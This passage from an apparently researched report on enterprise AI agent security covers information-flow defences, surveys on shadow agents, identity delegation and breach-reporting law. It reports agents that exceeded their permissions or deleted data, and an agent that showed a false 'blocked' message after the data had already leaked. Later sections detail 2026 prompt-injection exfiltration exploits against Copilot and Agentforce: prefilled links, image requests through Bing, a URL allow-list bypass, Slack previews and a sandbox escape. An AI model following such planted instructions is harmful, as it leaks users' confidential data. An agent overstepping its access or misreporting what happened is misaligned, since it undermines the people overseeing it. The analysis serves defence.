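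Once the text was in place, GPT-4.1 mini leaked the numbers about once in every 4 to 9 queries, Gemini 2.5 Flash once in 9 to 20, and GPT-4.1 once in 17 to 56. OpenAI's o4-mini leaked in only one of the six setups, about once in 500 queries. Naik and colleagues calculate that a company of 100 people could reach 500 queries in five days, so even this rate could lead to repeated leaks.

Claude Sonnet 4 withstood every attack in this test. In a variant without the notification agent, where the planted instruction was to put the numbers in the public table, Claude leaked them once every 78 to 500 queries. It leaked once every 6 to 16 queries when it was the coordinator and GPT-4.1 mini ran the other agents. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction, so Claude received what looked like a normal message from another agent.

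These models are all from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably leak less often. But the system's design is at fault as much as the models are. The access rules controlled who could open the private table, but not where its contents went next. A label on the Social Security numbers could have blocked the final email, but only if the agents passed the label along with the data. If the database agent had sent plain text, the notification agent would have had no label to check. Naik and colleagues didn't test labels. They recommend monitoring every exchange between agents, which again requires recognising an attack by its wording.

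Argus wouldn't necessarily help either, because it follows one agent and the programs that agent starts, and can't connect the actions of agents that run separately.

### Attacks that break no rule

Suppose Priya asks for a summary of the week's enquiries, and a competitor has sent an email telling the model to report that Hadley Water has cancelled its order. The quarantined model writes the false summary and the agent gives it to Priya. She is allowed to read everything in it, so no policy blocks it, and Larkfield loses the order. Costa and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in FIDES. They note that a company could also require a message's content to come from trusted sources, but that this would rule out any summary of outside email.

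An attacker can also influence the yes-or-no answers that FIDES lets through. If the agent may create a calendar entry whenever an email asks for a meeting, an attacker can fill the calendar with meeting requests. The restriction limits the attacker to actions the company has already allowed, which is a good reason to allow only a few.

An agent's choices can also leak data. If a deceived agent fetches a harmless page twelve times because a confidential discount is 12%, the site's owner can learn the discount by counting the requests. FIDES controls where data is sent directly and doesn't claim to stop this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues think blocking all such leaks would be too restrictive, because the agent could do almost nothing visible after reading a secret. Tallam and Miller suggest limiting how often an agent may repeat a step when the number of repetitions depends on confidential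 data, which seems worth doing.

These systems don't prevent mistakes that an agent makes without being deceived. In one AgentDojo task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious bank transaction. FIDES had hidden the transactions' descriptions, so the model judged one suspicious by its size alone and changed the password. The policy allowed the change because the context was trusted. PocketOS's deletion could have passed the same check, and a token without permission to delete would have been a better defence.

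### Who writes the policies

These systems need a policy for every tool, and somebody has to write it and keep it correct when the tool changes. Microsoft has released a gateway that adds labels to existing MCP servers. For each tool, a company must describe the structure of the tool's results, write a function that carries labels from inputs to results, and write or choose a policy. If Larkfield's three connectors offered ten tools each, there would be ninety tasks. Tallam and Miller warn that large organisations with hundreds of such interfaces will end up with duplicated and inconsistent rules. They also point out that a second model adds delay and expense.

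Microsoft proposes a shortcut that uses the descriptions MCP servers can already attach to their tools. An agent could freely use a tool marked as read-only and internal, but would need a person's approval to use one marked as destructive. This would save a lot of work, but it relies on the server's author to describe the tools honestly.

Another drawback of CaMeL's policies is that the interpreter checks each call only when it reaches it. Suppose the incident team must approve before an agent disconnects a computer from the network. CaMeL might run an hour of analysis before it detects that the plan has no step for requesting approval. CaMeLoT, an extension by Nikolaou and colleagues, checks the whole plan against such rules before it starts. If the plan breaks a rule, the checker shows how, and the planning model can add the missing step. The check is deliberately conservative about loops,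 so it may reject some safe plans.

### Which products use these designs

By mid-2026 Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub had begun to add information-flow control to products, but only as experimental features that developers had to switch on. Microsoft added FIDES to Agent Framework, its toolkit for building agents, and announced it on 20 May in *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). GitHub's MCP server can now label what it returns. GitHub Copilot CLI, a command-line programming agent, can enforce policies for some of that server's tools, but not yet for the rest or for other MCP servers.

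GitHub's labels would stop the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025, in which a public issue made an agent publish the contents of private repositories. Issues from public repositories count as untrusted, and an agent that has read both an untrusted issue and private files is not allowed to post publicly. But everything in a private repository counts as trusted, which is reasonable for code the company's staff wrote but less so for a customer's bug report that someone pasted in.

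Microsoft's Agent Framework has a riskier default. If a developer forgets to label a tool, the framework treats the tool's results as trusted and public, so its policies would let planted text direct the agent and let private data leave. Microsoft has asked developers whether the framework should treat unlabelled results as untrusted instead. That would be much safer for a company with dozens of connectors, but the agent would ask for approval more often until all the tools were labelled.

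Neither of Microsoft's announcements says that Microsoft 365 Copilot, the product EchoLeak attacked, uses these controls.

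## 2026: Companies find agents they cannot count or trace

A company's data labels and tool policies can only cover the agents it knows about. Agents that people use for work without the security team's knowledge or approval are called shadow agents. Most companies in the surveys published in 2026 had found some.

### How agents multiply out of sight

Suppose a Larkfield salesperson finds an online agent advertised for chasing overdue quotations. She signs in with her work account and clicks "Allow", and the customer database issues an access token to the agent's maker. From then on, the maker's servers contact the database directly. Larkfield's network and laptop monitors don't record this traffic because it doesn't pass through them. The token may keep working even after she closes the page and stops using the agent.

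Ofer Klein, who runs the AI security firm Reco, gave a similar example in TheStreet's *AI adoption is accelerating faster than its security layer*. An employee connects an agent to Salesforce on a Tuesday, and by Thursday it is sending emails in someone's name without the security team knowing it exists.

Employees know better than their security chiefs how often this happens. In a survey of 2,000 British and American employees published by BlackFog (2026), which sells protection against data theft, 49% said they used AI tools their employer hadn't approved. Those tools include ordinary chatbots, so the share using unapproved agents is probably much lower.

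Some agents run on the employee's own machine. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites an internet-wide scan by the security company Bitdefender that found more than 135,000 copies of the agent OpenClaw exposed online, many with default settings. The count includes copies run by private users as well as companies.

Suppliers add agents too. BRG blames features that vendors switch on by default, and SecurityBrief UK says an agent built into existing software can inherit permissions the company approved long before. Agents could therefore appear at Larkfield without anyone there installing them. The Cloud Security Alliance's *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments* (2026) adds that an agent can start as a plugin or a quick internal script, and that building one often feels like making a shortcut.

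Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) points out that agents can create other agents. A coordinating agent might start a separate agent for each of thirty customers in the morning and shut them all down by lunchtime. A company that updates its list of agents once a month would miss them.

### Four users behind one key

Larkfield's customer database accepts a single API key, which three agents now share. Marcus, an administrator, has also pasted it into a script on his laptop. The first three columns below come from one morning's audit log. The last column shows who was responsible for each entry, which the database doesn't record.

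| Time | Account | Action | Who did it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | crm-key-1 | Read Hadley Water's record | Sales agent, for Priya |
| 10:03 | crm-key-1 | Exported 400 contacts | Marketing agent |
| 10:04 | crm-key-1 | Read Hadley Water's record | Forecasting agent, on a timer |
| 10:05 | crm-key-1 | Changed Hadley Water's discount | Marcus |

If the new discount is wrong, Larkfield has four possible sources of the error to check. It also can't safely cancel the key, because that would stop all three agents.

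Delegation also splits the record of a request across several logs. Suppose Priya asks a planning agent for a briefing on Hadley Water, and the planning agent passes the job to a research agent, which queries the database. The planning agent's log lists Priya as the requester, the research agent's log lists the planning agent, and the database's log records only the key. To trace the query back to Priya, an investigator needs all three logs and a way to match their entries.

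Losing Priya's name also weakens access control. Because the request doesn't identify her, the database applies the key's permissions instead of hers. A trainee who asked for the same briefing could get the finance department's credit notes.

Running the agent under Priya's own login would keep her name in the log, but the log would also list the agent's unrequested actions as hers.

### What the surveys asked about unknown agents

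The most quoted figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026), in which 82% of respondents said their organisation had discovered previously unknown agents in the past year, and 41% said this had happened several times. Yet 68% reported high confidence in their visibility into agents. The alliance, a non-profit that promotes good security practice, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Token Security, which sells software for finding and controlling agents, paid for the study and helped write the questions.

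The headline overstates the finding. Respondents could count only agents that somebody had discovered, so the figure leaves out those that are still unknown. It also counts a respondent who found one forgotten script the same as one who found fifty agents reading customer files.

The alliance sees the two percentages as a sign of misplaced confidence. At least half of the respondents must have given both answers, since 82% and 68% add up to 150%. Some were surely overconfident, but a company that searched thoroughly, found unknown agents and shut them down would also give both answers, and its confidence might be justified.

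Okta, which sells identity software, surveyed 306 security executives for its *Global CISO Insights 2026*, and 47% were confident they could identify all the AI agents in their environment.

Cybersecurity Insiders and the identity firm Saviynt used an even stricter standard in their survey, which found that 92% of companies lacked *full* visibility into the AI identities in their systems. Enterprise DNA's *92% of Businesses Have No Visibility Into Their AI Agents* reports this survey, but its title overstates the result. It would be more surprising if many companies claimed to see everything. Enterprise DNA gives no sample size and seems to mix in a figure from another company's survey, that only 24% can see which agents communicate with each other. A more useful result is that 75% had found unsanctioned AI tools, which is close to the alliance's 82%.

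### Who can trace an agent's actions

Baron (2026), in *Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI*, asked how companies identify their agents. This was another Cloud Security Alliance study from January 2026, with 228 respondents. Aembit, which sells access management for agents, paid for it and helped write the questions. Respondents could choose more than one answer:

- 52% used an application or workload identity, which belongs to a program
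- 43% used a shared or generic service account
- 36% gave the agent its own identity
- 31% ran agents under a human user's identity

The best-known result is that 68% couldn't "very clearly" distinguish an agent's actions from a person's. The Cloud Security Alliance left "very" out of the headline on its announcement, which makes the problem look worse, because a company that could usually tell the two apart would still have been among the 68%.

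In the same survey, 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to the underlying context or initiator. This seems to contradict the Cloud Security Alliance's *The Visibility Gap in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), in which 28% could reliably do so. The identity company Strata commissioned that study, which had 285 respondents.

Most of the difference comes from the wording. The 28% could trace actions across *all* their environments, and another 46% could do so in some, for a total of 74%. Baron's 69% consists of the 25% of respondents who strongly agreed and those who somewhat agreed. The two studies therefore match quite well. In both, about a quarter of respondents claim good tracing, and nearly three-quarters claim at least some.

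### Four different incident rates

The surveys disagree much more about how often agents cause harm.

Gravitee's *AI agents blamed for security incidents at 9 in 10 healthcare firms* (2026) describes a survey by the polling company Opinion Matters for Gravitee, which sells agent management software. CSO Online's *1.5 million AI agents are at risk of going rogue* (2026) quotes the survey's main question, whether the organisation had "experienced or suspected" an agent-related security or privacy incident. Zenity, which sells agent security, paid for the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026). Coker's *Half of Security Leaders Report Sensitive Data Exposure Through AI Tools* (2026) covers BlackFog's latest survey.

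| Sponsor | Respondents | Date | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zenity | 445 IT and security professionals | September and November 2025 | A security incident involving an AI agent in the past year | 47% |
| Gravitee | 750 technology executives, US and UK | December 2025 | An agent-related incident, experienced *or suspected*, in the past year | 88% |
| Token Security | 418 IT and security professionals | January 2026 | At least one agent-related incident in the past year | 65% |
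| BlackFog | 400 security decision-makers, US and UK | Published November 2026 | Sensitive data exposed through an AI tool | 47% |

These figures count different things, so they can't be averaged into a single rate. Gravitee's figure includes suspected incidents that may not have happened. BlackFog's covers AI tools in general, so it includes cases such as an employee pasting a contract into a chatbot. It also leaves out incidents that exposed no data.

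The Zenity and Token Security rows are the most useful to compare because the same organisation ran both surveys. Their questions look similar and cover mostly the same months, yet the results differ by 18 percentage points. With samples this large, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about 7 points. The rest of the gap must come mainly from the wording or from who chose to answer. Neither survey used a random sample of companies, and people who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer a survey about them.

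Respondents may not agree on what an agent is either. When the Cloud Security Alliance reported how many agents companies had, it said the figures showed confusion about what counts as autonomous. In Baron's survey, 63% said teams within their own organisation described agents inconsistently.

Reported incident rates also depend on how closely companies monitor their agents. Among the industries in Gravitee's survey, healthcare had the smallest share of unmonitored agents, at 42%, but the largest share of companies reporting incidents, at over 90%. Monitoring may have revealed incidents that other industries missed. If so, a company that improves its logs could look less safe in next year's survey.

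### Three million agents

Gravitee's claim that large American and British companies run three million agents is an extrapolation. CSO Online explains that the average respondent reported 36.9 agents, which Gravitee multiplied by the estimated number of businesses with at least 250 employees:

36.9 × (77,000 + 8,250) ≈ 3.15 million

This assumes that the 750 executives represent all 85,250 businesses, including those with no agents and no interest in answering. A few respondents with hundreds of agents could also raise the average considerably.

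Gravitee (2026) estimated that 47% of agents were not actively monitored or secured, which gives the 1.5 million "at risk of going rogue". CSO Online put that share at 53%. The two figures add up to 100%, so somebody may have swapped the monitored and unmonitored shares. Gravitee's figures for individual industries range from 42% to 50%, which makes 47% more plausible. "Going rogue" is Gravitee's phrase for what an unmonitored agent might do, and the survey didn't measure whether any did.

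### What Reco measured

Reco's *The State of Agent Security 2026* (2026) analysed 500 published MCP servers as well as company data, so others can check part of its work. Half of the servers could run shell commands, which control the computer directly. 62% could both read local data and reach the internet, and two in five could do all three.

A connector that can read files and reach the internet has two of the three elements of Willison's lethal trifecta, so an agent that uses it has all three once it reads a stranger's text. Klein's company reasonably argues that people who install such a tool usually have one of its abilities in mind and approve the others without thinking.

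Anybody could download these tools, and Reco did not find them running inside companies. Each server counts equally, however many users it has. Infosecurity Magazine's *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight* also reported that 62% had all three abilities, which overstates Reco's result by about half.

The "four in five" in that headline comes from a different source, the activity Reco records on its customers' systems. Those customers may not be typical, and only Reco can check the figure.

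### How sponsors can distort the results

All these sponsors sell something that addresses the problem they asked about. *BlackFog Launches ADX Vision 2.0* (Robb, 2026) announced a product for controlling agents five weeks before BlackFog published its survey. These interests don't mean anybody invented the answers, and the alliance's own analysts interpreted the results of its studies, which is some protection. But a sponsor that helps write a questionnaire can influence which problems it covers, and companies have little reason to publicise a survey that finds nothing wrong.

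More of the visible distortion comes from how companies describe survey results than from the surveys themselves. In the Zenity study, 53% said agents had exceeded their intended permissions and 8% said their agents never did. Ben Kliger, Zenity's chief executive, said that such violations were "routine for 9 in 10 organizations", apparently counting everyone who had not answered "never". Gravitee's March announcement said that over 80% of organisations in every major industry "admit to AI-related data leaks", but its survey question covered any security or privacy incident, including suspected ones.

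Osterman Research's *Some thoughts on Salt Security’s State of AI and API security report* (2026) notes that most of the studies Osterman sees find a gap between how quickly companies deploy agents and how well they protect them. This agreement is some evidence that the gap is real, but it is weaker than the number of studies suggests because many of the sponsors share the same commercial interest.

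A few findings are still credible. Large majorities in two surveys had found agents or AI tools they hadn't known about or approved, which is a definite event that respondents can remember. Agents commonly use shared accounts or a person's identity. Few companies claim to trace agents well everywhere, and respondents have little reason to exaggerate their own weakness. Reco's count of what connectors can do is also useful, though limited. None of the surveys supports a reliable estimate of how often agents leak data or how many agents exist.

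### The dispute over the cause

**Agents inherit poor access control.** Cosgrove (2026) takes this view in *AI agents don’t create new risk. They inherit it*. Shane Barney of Keeper Security similarly says in Security Boulevard's *AI Agents* that AI "doesn’t invent new attack vectors" and mainly makes attacks faster. There is good evidence that access was already too broad. In a survey of 3,120 security and IT managers reported by Fortune (2026), only 39% of companies could fully classify their data. A company that doesn't know which files are sensitive can't sensibly restrict an agent's access to them. In Baron's survey, 74% agreed that agents often get more access than they need.

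The best argument for restricting access first is that it also limits agents nobody has found. If a salesperson's account can't open credit notes, neither can an agent she connects to it. TheStreet cites research by the access-control company Teleport in which 17% of organisations that enforced least privilege for agents had incidents, compared with 76% of those that didn't. Companies that restrict access are probably careful in other ways too, so the gap doesn't show how much the restrictions helped.

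But old permissions are riskier when an agent uses them, because the agent can search all the files that Priya never opened and take instructions from one of them.

Companies have to find their agents before they can oversee them. The Cloud Security Alliance argues that companies increasingly let agents work freely within limits and step in only when something looks wrong. An agent nobody knows about has no agreed limits, no reviewer and no retirement date. Manish Jain of Info-Tech Research Group told CSO Online that the real issue was "invisible AI" rather than rogue AI.

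But a company can know about an agent without knowing what it is doing. In *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, O'Flaherty (2026) quotes Zack Korman, who found the missing Copilot records in 2025. Korman asks whether a company would notice if a developer gave Codex a long task and walked away, and the agent started hacking somebody else. This could happen with an agent that is on every list the company keeps.

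Many serious incidents would have happened even if the companies had a complete list of their agents, so discovery alone is not enough. Jason Lemkin and PocketOS both knew about the agents that deleted their data, and Microsoft's customers knew they had Copilot. In BlackFog's survey, 77% of the companies that had exposed data said an approved tool was involved. These cases are not a fair sample, because an unknown agent is less likely to appear in any report.

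**Knowing which agents exist changes little without enforcement.** In Security Boulevard's *Managing AI Agents Is Not Just a Visibility Issue*, Roey Eliyahu of Salt Security called the 82% finding a governance crisis and "not a visibility problem". He was particularly worried about "zombie" agents, which have outlived their purpose but still hold working credentials. A company can list one for years without removing its access.

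Speed is a stronger argument for this view. The request that deleted PocketOS's data took nine seconds, so a live display of the agent's actions would have shown the deletion too late to stop it. In the Token Security study, only 11% of respondents said their organisation automatically blocks an agent's action when it exceeds the agent's limits, while 24% said theirs requires the action to be logged. BlackFog found that 35% had a written policy on what employees may put in prompts but no technical means of enforcing it.

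The disagreement is partly about what to do first. The case for starting with access control seems strongest for a company with a limited budget, because narrower permissions protect it before it has found every agent. It could start with its most sensitive data and block irreversible actions at the services that would carry them out. It still needs a list of agents to find out who owns them and to switch them off, but it shouldn't wait for a complete list before restricting access.

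### Inventories and owners

An agent inventory should say where each agent runs, what it can reach, which credentials it holds, who approved it and who owns it now. In the Strata study, only 21% of respondents had an inventory that updated in real time, 32% had records that didn't, and 32% planned to build an inventory within a year.

Larkfield would do better to start with records that its services already produce than with a form for departments to fill in, which will miss the agents that nobody thinks of as agents. Its mail and customer systems can list the outside applications that hold access tokens, and its AI suppliers' invoices show who is paying for model use. Searching laptops for MCP configuration files would find many local agents. All of these searches could still miss an agent that uses an employee's personal account and pasted text.

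Each agent then needs an owner who can explain its purpose and has the authority to stop it. In the Zenity study, only 15% of respondents said more than three-quarters of their agents had a defined owner. If an owner leaves, Larkfield should assign the agent to somebody else or switch it off.

Only 21% in the Token Security study had a formal process for retiring agents. To retire an agent, its owner has to cancel its credentials at every service, because a copy of its key may still work after the program is deleted. The owner also has to remove any saved memory that nobody needs.

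Vendors sell products for parts of this work. Token Security's product discovers agents and manages them until they are retired, while Aembit's controls their access and credentials. BlackFog's runs on the employee's computer, which suits local agents, but it can't directly monitor requests that start on another company's servers, as ShadowLeak's did. Before paying for a product that claims complete visibility, Larkfield should hide a few agents and ask the vendor to find them.

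### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

If each of Larkfield's three agents had its own identity, Marcus could tell them apart in the log and cancel one without stopping the others. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID provides such identities. But an identity doesn't show who asked for the work or why the agent did it.

Short-lived credentials limit the harm from theft because a copy left in a log soon stops working. In Baron's survey, 20% of respondents said their agents' credentials changed continuously or with each use, 9% said they rarely or never changed, and a third didn't know.

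An attacker who steals long-lived access can do great damage. According to TheStreet, in August 2025 an attacker used tokens stolen from a Salesforce integration to reach customer data at more than 700 organisations. The requests looked legitimate because they came from a connection the customers trusted. Shorter token lifetimes would have limited how long each stolen token worked, but only if the attacker couldn't renew it. Many systems issue a second, longer-lived token for renewals, and that token needs at least as much protection as the first.

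A token's expiry time doesn't help when the agent is deceived, because a planted instruction can take effect within seconds, while the token is still valid.

### A token with two names

A token can restore the name lost in delegation by identifying both the user and the agent. An OAuth extension called Token Exchange has provided a standard way to do this since 2020. When Priya asks the sales agent for a record, the harness sends proof of both identities to Larkfield's login service and gets back a token that names Priya as the subject and the sales agent as the actor. The database can then require both to have permission and log both names.

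If the sales agent passes the job to a research agent, the next token still has Priya as its subject, but it lists the research agent as the current actor and can list the sales agent as an earlier one. The log then shows the whole chain. Under the standard, earlier actors are for information only, so access to the database depends on Priya and the research agent.

This works only if every service in the chain accepts such tokens and saves the names. A single old database that accepts only an API key leaves a gap in the record. When an incoming email starts the run, there is no user to name, so the log should identify the email and the person who approved that kind of run. Inserting Priya's name would make the record false.

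NIST's agent identity project covers the same problem but was still at the consultation stage in November 2026. TheStreet reports that NIST also launched a broader AI Agent Standards Initiative in February. Until these efforts produce agreed requirements, buyers will have to test whether different vendors' tokens and logs work together.

### What a company must reconstruct after a breach

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company responsible for personal data to report a breach to its regulator without undue delay, and within 72 hours of becoming aware of it where feasible. Breaches unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk are exempt. If the risk is high, the company generally has to tell those affected too.

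A breach under GDPR includes accidental loss and alteration as well as disclosure, so an agent that deletes customer records can trigger these duties without any attacker. The duties apply only to information about people, such as Dana Ortiz's name and work email address. Hadley Water's discount isn't personal data on its own.

The company's report must describe what happened, the likely consequences and what the company is doing about them. Where possible, it must also give the categories and approximate numbers of people and records affected. Suppose Larkfield has European customers and learns that somebody has stolen crm-key-1. The log records an export of 400 contacts at 10:03, but not whether the marketing agent or the thief made it. Larkfield has three days to find out or report what it knows, and can add details later.

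BlackFog's survey suggests that many companies would struggle to trace data sent through AI tools. Mitchell (2026), in *BlackFog warns approved AI tools expose sensitive data*, says the respondents came from companies with more than 500 employees, which should have better records than most. Yet only 48% could provide any record of the types of data that had left through AI tools, and 62% could identify the users or departments that sent it.

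GDPR also requires companies to document every personal data breach, including those they don't have to report. A supplier that processes data for a company must tell the company about a breach without undue delay, but only once the supplier knows about it. The providers whose breaches Dragos discovered had not known about them. GDPR doesn't specifically require companies to save an agent's prompts, and its limits on keeping personal data give them a reason not to save prompts forever.

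The EU AI Act has specific logging rules, but only for high-risk systems. Such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its life, and the company using it must keep any logs it controls for at least six months, unless other laws require otherwise. An agent that screens job applicants would normally count as high-risk. The rules don't apply to Larkfield's sales agent, which quotes prices to other businesses and would not count as high-risk.

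The EU AI Act's duties for most high-risk uses were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as recruitment. In May 2026 TheStreet still reported that the Act would be enforced from August. A company that runs high-risk agents should check the amended Act before relying on either date.

It should also check how long its suppliers keep records. Microsoft's audit service keeps records of other companies' AI applications for 180 days, which is at least one day short of six calendar months.

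## June to December 2026: Patched products leak again and attackers adopt the method

Larkfield could give every agent an owner and a narrow token, but it would still depend on its suppliers to fix faults in the products it buys. Microsoft and Salesforce fixed such faults in 2025, after EchoLeak and ForcedLeak. Between June and December 2026, researchers made Microsoft 365 Copilot and Agentforce leak data again, and found a similar fault in Microsoft's consumer assistant.

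Varonis, a data-security firm, found two of these attacks. *SearchLeak* (Taler, 2026) describes one on the search page of Microsoft 365 Copilot, and *CoSnitch* (Varonis, 2026) describes one on Copilot Personal, the consumer product. Zenity's research team found SalesBleed, an attack on Agentforce. Cato AI Labs, which was called Aim Labs when it discovered EchoLeak, found the three ReLeak attacks.

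| Attack | Entry point | What the user had to do | Data within reach | Way out | Fixed in 2026 | Known exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SearchLeak | Link to a Microsoft address | Click the link | Email, calendar, SharePoint and OneDrive files | Image request through Bing | Early June | Varonis mentions none |
| CoSnitch | Link to Copilot Personal | Click the link | Copilot chats, plus Gmail, Google Drive and Calendar if connected | Data sent to the attacker's server | 18 August | Varonis found none |
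| SalesBleed | Public web form | Ask Agentforce about the new lead | Sales leads and customer accounts | Image request or Slack link preview | 19 August to 21 September | No public report |
| ReLeak (code) | Unopened email | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Emails, chats and files open to the user | Code run in Copilot's sandbox | 17 September | Cato knows of none |
| ReLeak (files) | Unopened email | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Emails, chats and files open to the user | Link in a file that Copilot saved | 11 November | Cato knows of none |
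| ReLeak (images) | Unopened email | Ask Copilot an ordinary question | Emails, chats and files open to the user | Image request through Bing | 15 November | Cato knows of none |

### Links that filled in the request

The SearchLeak link opened Copilot's search page at a genuine Microsoft address, with the attacker's text already in the search box. Copilot followed that text as instructions without the employee typing anything. Taler notes that the link got past ordinary anti-phishing tools because the address belonged to Microsoft.

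The instructions were to find an email and put its subject line into the address of a picture. Microsoft had a filter that turned any web-page code in Copilot's answer into plain text, but it ran only once the answer was complete, and the browser requested the picture while Copilot was still writing. Copilot's list of permitted domains didn't block the request because it went to Bing, which was on the list. Bing's image search then fetched the supposed picture from the attacker's server, and in doing so passed the subject line to the attacker. In Taler's example, the subject line contained a security code.

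SearchLeak would also cause problems for designs that track where text came from, such as CaMeL and FIDES. They treat the user's request as trusted, and in SearchLeak the attacker's text arrived where that request normally goes. A company using such a system would have to label any text that came from a link as untrusted, even though it looks as if the employee typed it.

Daily Security Review's *CVE-2026-42824* dates Microsoft's repair to early June, before Varonis published on 15 June. Microsoft took far longer to fix CoSnitch, repairing it eight months after Varonis reported it in December 2025.

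CoSnitch also began with a link that ran the attacker's prompt as soon as the page opened. The researchers found the way in by questioning Copilot. It explained why each time it refused a request, and they used each explanation to plan the next question, according to TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*. In another part of the attack, a web page planted instructions in Copilot's long-term memory when the user asked for a summary. The instructions remained even after a password change. Rehberger had planted instructions in ChatGPT's memory in a similar way in 2024.

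Breached.Company says CoSnitch didn't affect enterprise versions of Copilot, whereas Varonis describes it as taking data from enterprises. Both could be right, because an employee can connect a work account to the personal version of Copilot. The company's security staff would then have no control over when Microsoft fixed the fault, and might not know that anyone was using it.

### SalesBleed

Like ForcedLeak a year earlier, SalesBleed entered through a public Web-to-Lead form. Text planted in the form took effect when an employee asked Agentforce about the lead. Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, points out that the text could take effect again with every later request about the same lead.

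*Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026) explains that the attack reached beyond leads because, in Zenity's test environment, the part of Agentforce that handled general customer records could also read the table of existing customer accounts. Zenity extracted company names, deal sizes and email addresses. It could also have requested anything else the agent's search tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes contacts, according to the passage of Zenity's report that Poireault quotes.

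Zenity got past Trusted URLs, the control that Salesforce had relied on since ForcedLeak to block untrusted addresses. Antipov says that the check mishandled some domain endings and character sequences, so it accepted an address it should have rejected. The agent put the customer data into the address of a picture, and the employee's browser requested the picture.

Agentforce could then show the employee a message that its security policy had blocked the content, although the data had already leaked. This false message may be worse than none, because the employee would have reason to think the protection had worked and might not report anything.

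Accounts differ slightly on how the data left. Poireault describes a route based on DNS, the system computers use to look up a site by name. An attacker who owns a domain can see lookups for any name under it, so data placed in the name leaks as soon as a computer looks it up. Antipov describes an ordinary image request. The difference matters to anyone searching old records for signs of the attack, because a network monitor can often record site names even when encryption hides the rest of the address. Data hidden in a name might therefore still be in those records.

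In a second version, the agent put the link in a Slack message. Slack fetched the link to generate a preview, which delivered the data without anyone clicking. Willison had warned in 2024 that such previews could do this.

Zenity also found that Agentforce could reply in Slack discussions without asking the employee to confirm or clearly showing who had started the action. An outsider could therefore use a web form to post a phishing message inside the company under the name of its own agent. Staff who are taught to distrust messages from strangers might trust one from a tool their employer had installed. Investigators would also struggle to tell on whose authority the agent had posted.

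Zenity reported the faults on 1 June. It confirmed the repair of Trusted URLs on 19 August, although Poireault gives 18 August. From 20 August, Slack messages showed who was responsible. By 21 September, risky actions in Slack needed the user's confirmation by default. 三村 notes that SalesBleed has no CVE, so a company that tracks flaws by CVE number would have no entry for it.

### ReLeak and the sandbox

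Each of the three ReLeak attacks began as EchoLeak did, with an unopened email that Copilot retrieved while answering an ordinary question. Faisal (2026) reports in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* that Microsoft's injection defences blocked none of them.

The attacks differed in how the data left. One used an image and Bing, much as SearchLeak had, but without the click.

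In another, Copilot created and saved a Word, Excel, PowerPoint or PDF file containing a link with confidential data in its address. Microsoft's servers then processed the file in the background and contacted the address. Antipov reports that this happened between one and eight minutes after the conversation ended, even if the employee never opened the file. Because the request came from Microsoft's systems, monitoring software on the employee's laptop could not have detected it. An investigator who checked only for activity during the conversation would also have missed it.

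The last attack used Copilot's ability to write Python programs and run them in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate them from everything else. Antipov notes that Microsoft's documentation guarantees that no network traffic enters or leaves this sandbox, but Cato's researchers got Copilot to run code that sent confidential data from it straight to an outside server. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, and its severity score rose from 7.4 to 8.6 on review.

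Neither Antipov nor Faisal explains how the researchers broke the isolation. Microsoft may have configured the network block wrongly or overlooked a route that the block didn't cover. One failure was enough because the sandbox held both confidential data and code chosen by an attacker, with only the block between them and the internet. The sandbox must contain a spreadsheet to analyse it, and the code it runs comes from a model that may be following instructions in a stranger's email. A rule that kept private data out of the sandbox after Copilot had read outside email would have given Microsoft a second barrier.

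The block would not have stopped the document attack even if it had worked perfectly, because there the request came from Microsoft's file-processing servers.

In August, Knight (2026) reported another problem with Copilot's isolation in *AI sandbox escape uncovered in Microsoft Copilot flaw*. Rubrik Zero Labs had used a Word document to break out of Copilot's sandbox into Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. Companies can give the same code tool to agents they build in Copilot Studio, although Antipov says nobody has confirmed that those agents had the ReLeak flaw.

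Cato's researchers directed AI agents that did much of the searching. The agents wrote test cases, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted their next attempts. They worked much like the adaptive attacker Nasr and colleagues described, but their target was a commercial product that companies were using. This suggests that finding the next flaw will take skilled people less time than finding EchoLeak did.

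### What the patches closed and what they left open

Microsoft's June patch evidently stopped the version of SearchLeak that Varonis had demonstrated. Taler doesn't say which of the three faults Microsoft repaired, but a route through Bing still worked when Cato began sending its reports on 29 July. Taler had warned in June that any permitted domain that fetches user-supplied addresses could be used to send data out. Microsoft closed Cato's Bing route on 15 November, more than five months after it patched SearchLeak.

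This is the clearest sign in the series that a repair was too narrow. The other ReLeak exits depended on abilities that weren't part of EchoLeak, so even a perfect fix for EchoLeak could have left both faults in place. Faisal points out that each ability Copilot gained, such as writing files or running code, became another way for data to leave.

Salesforce's 2025 patch added a control on addresses, and its 2026 patch repaired that control. Strangers can still put text into the leads table, and agents still have to read it. 三村 describes Trusted URLs as one layer of defence that doesn't prevent injection. Asking for confirmation before a Slack post is an improvement because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it will work less well if employees confirm out of habit.

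Several of these products also shared the simpler fault of running a check too late. In SearchLeak, the filter cleaned up the answer after the browser had acted on it, and Agentforce announced a block after the data had gone. Antipov mentions a third case, from September, in which the programming tool Kiro could send data to an attacker before the user approved it. Vendors can fix this fault completely, without any advance in AI, by letting nothing leave until the check has finished.

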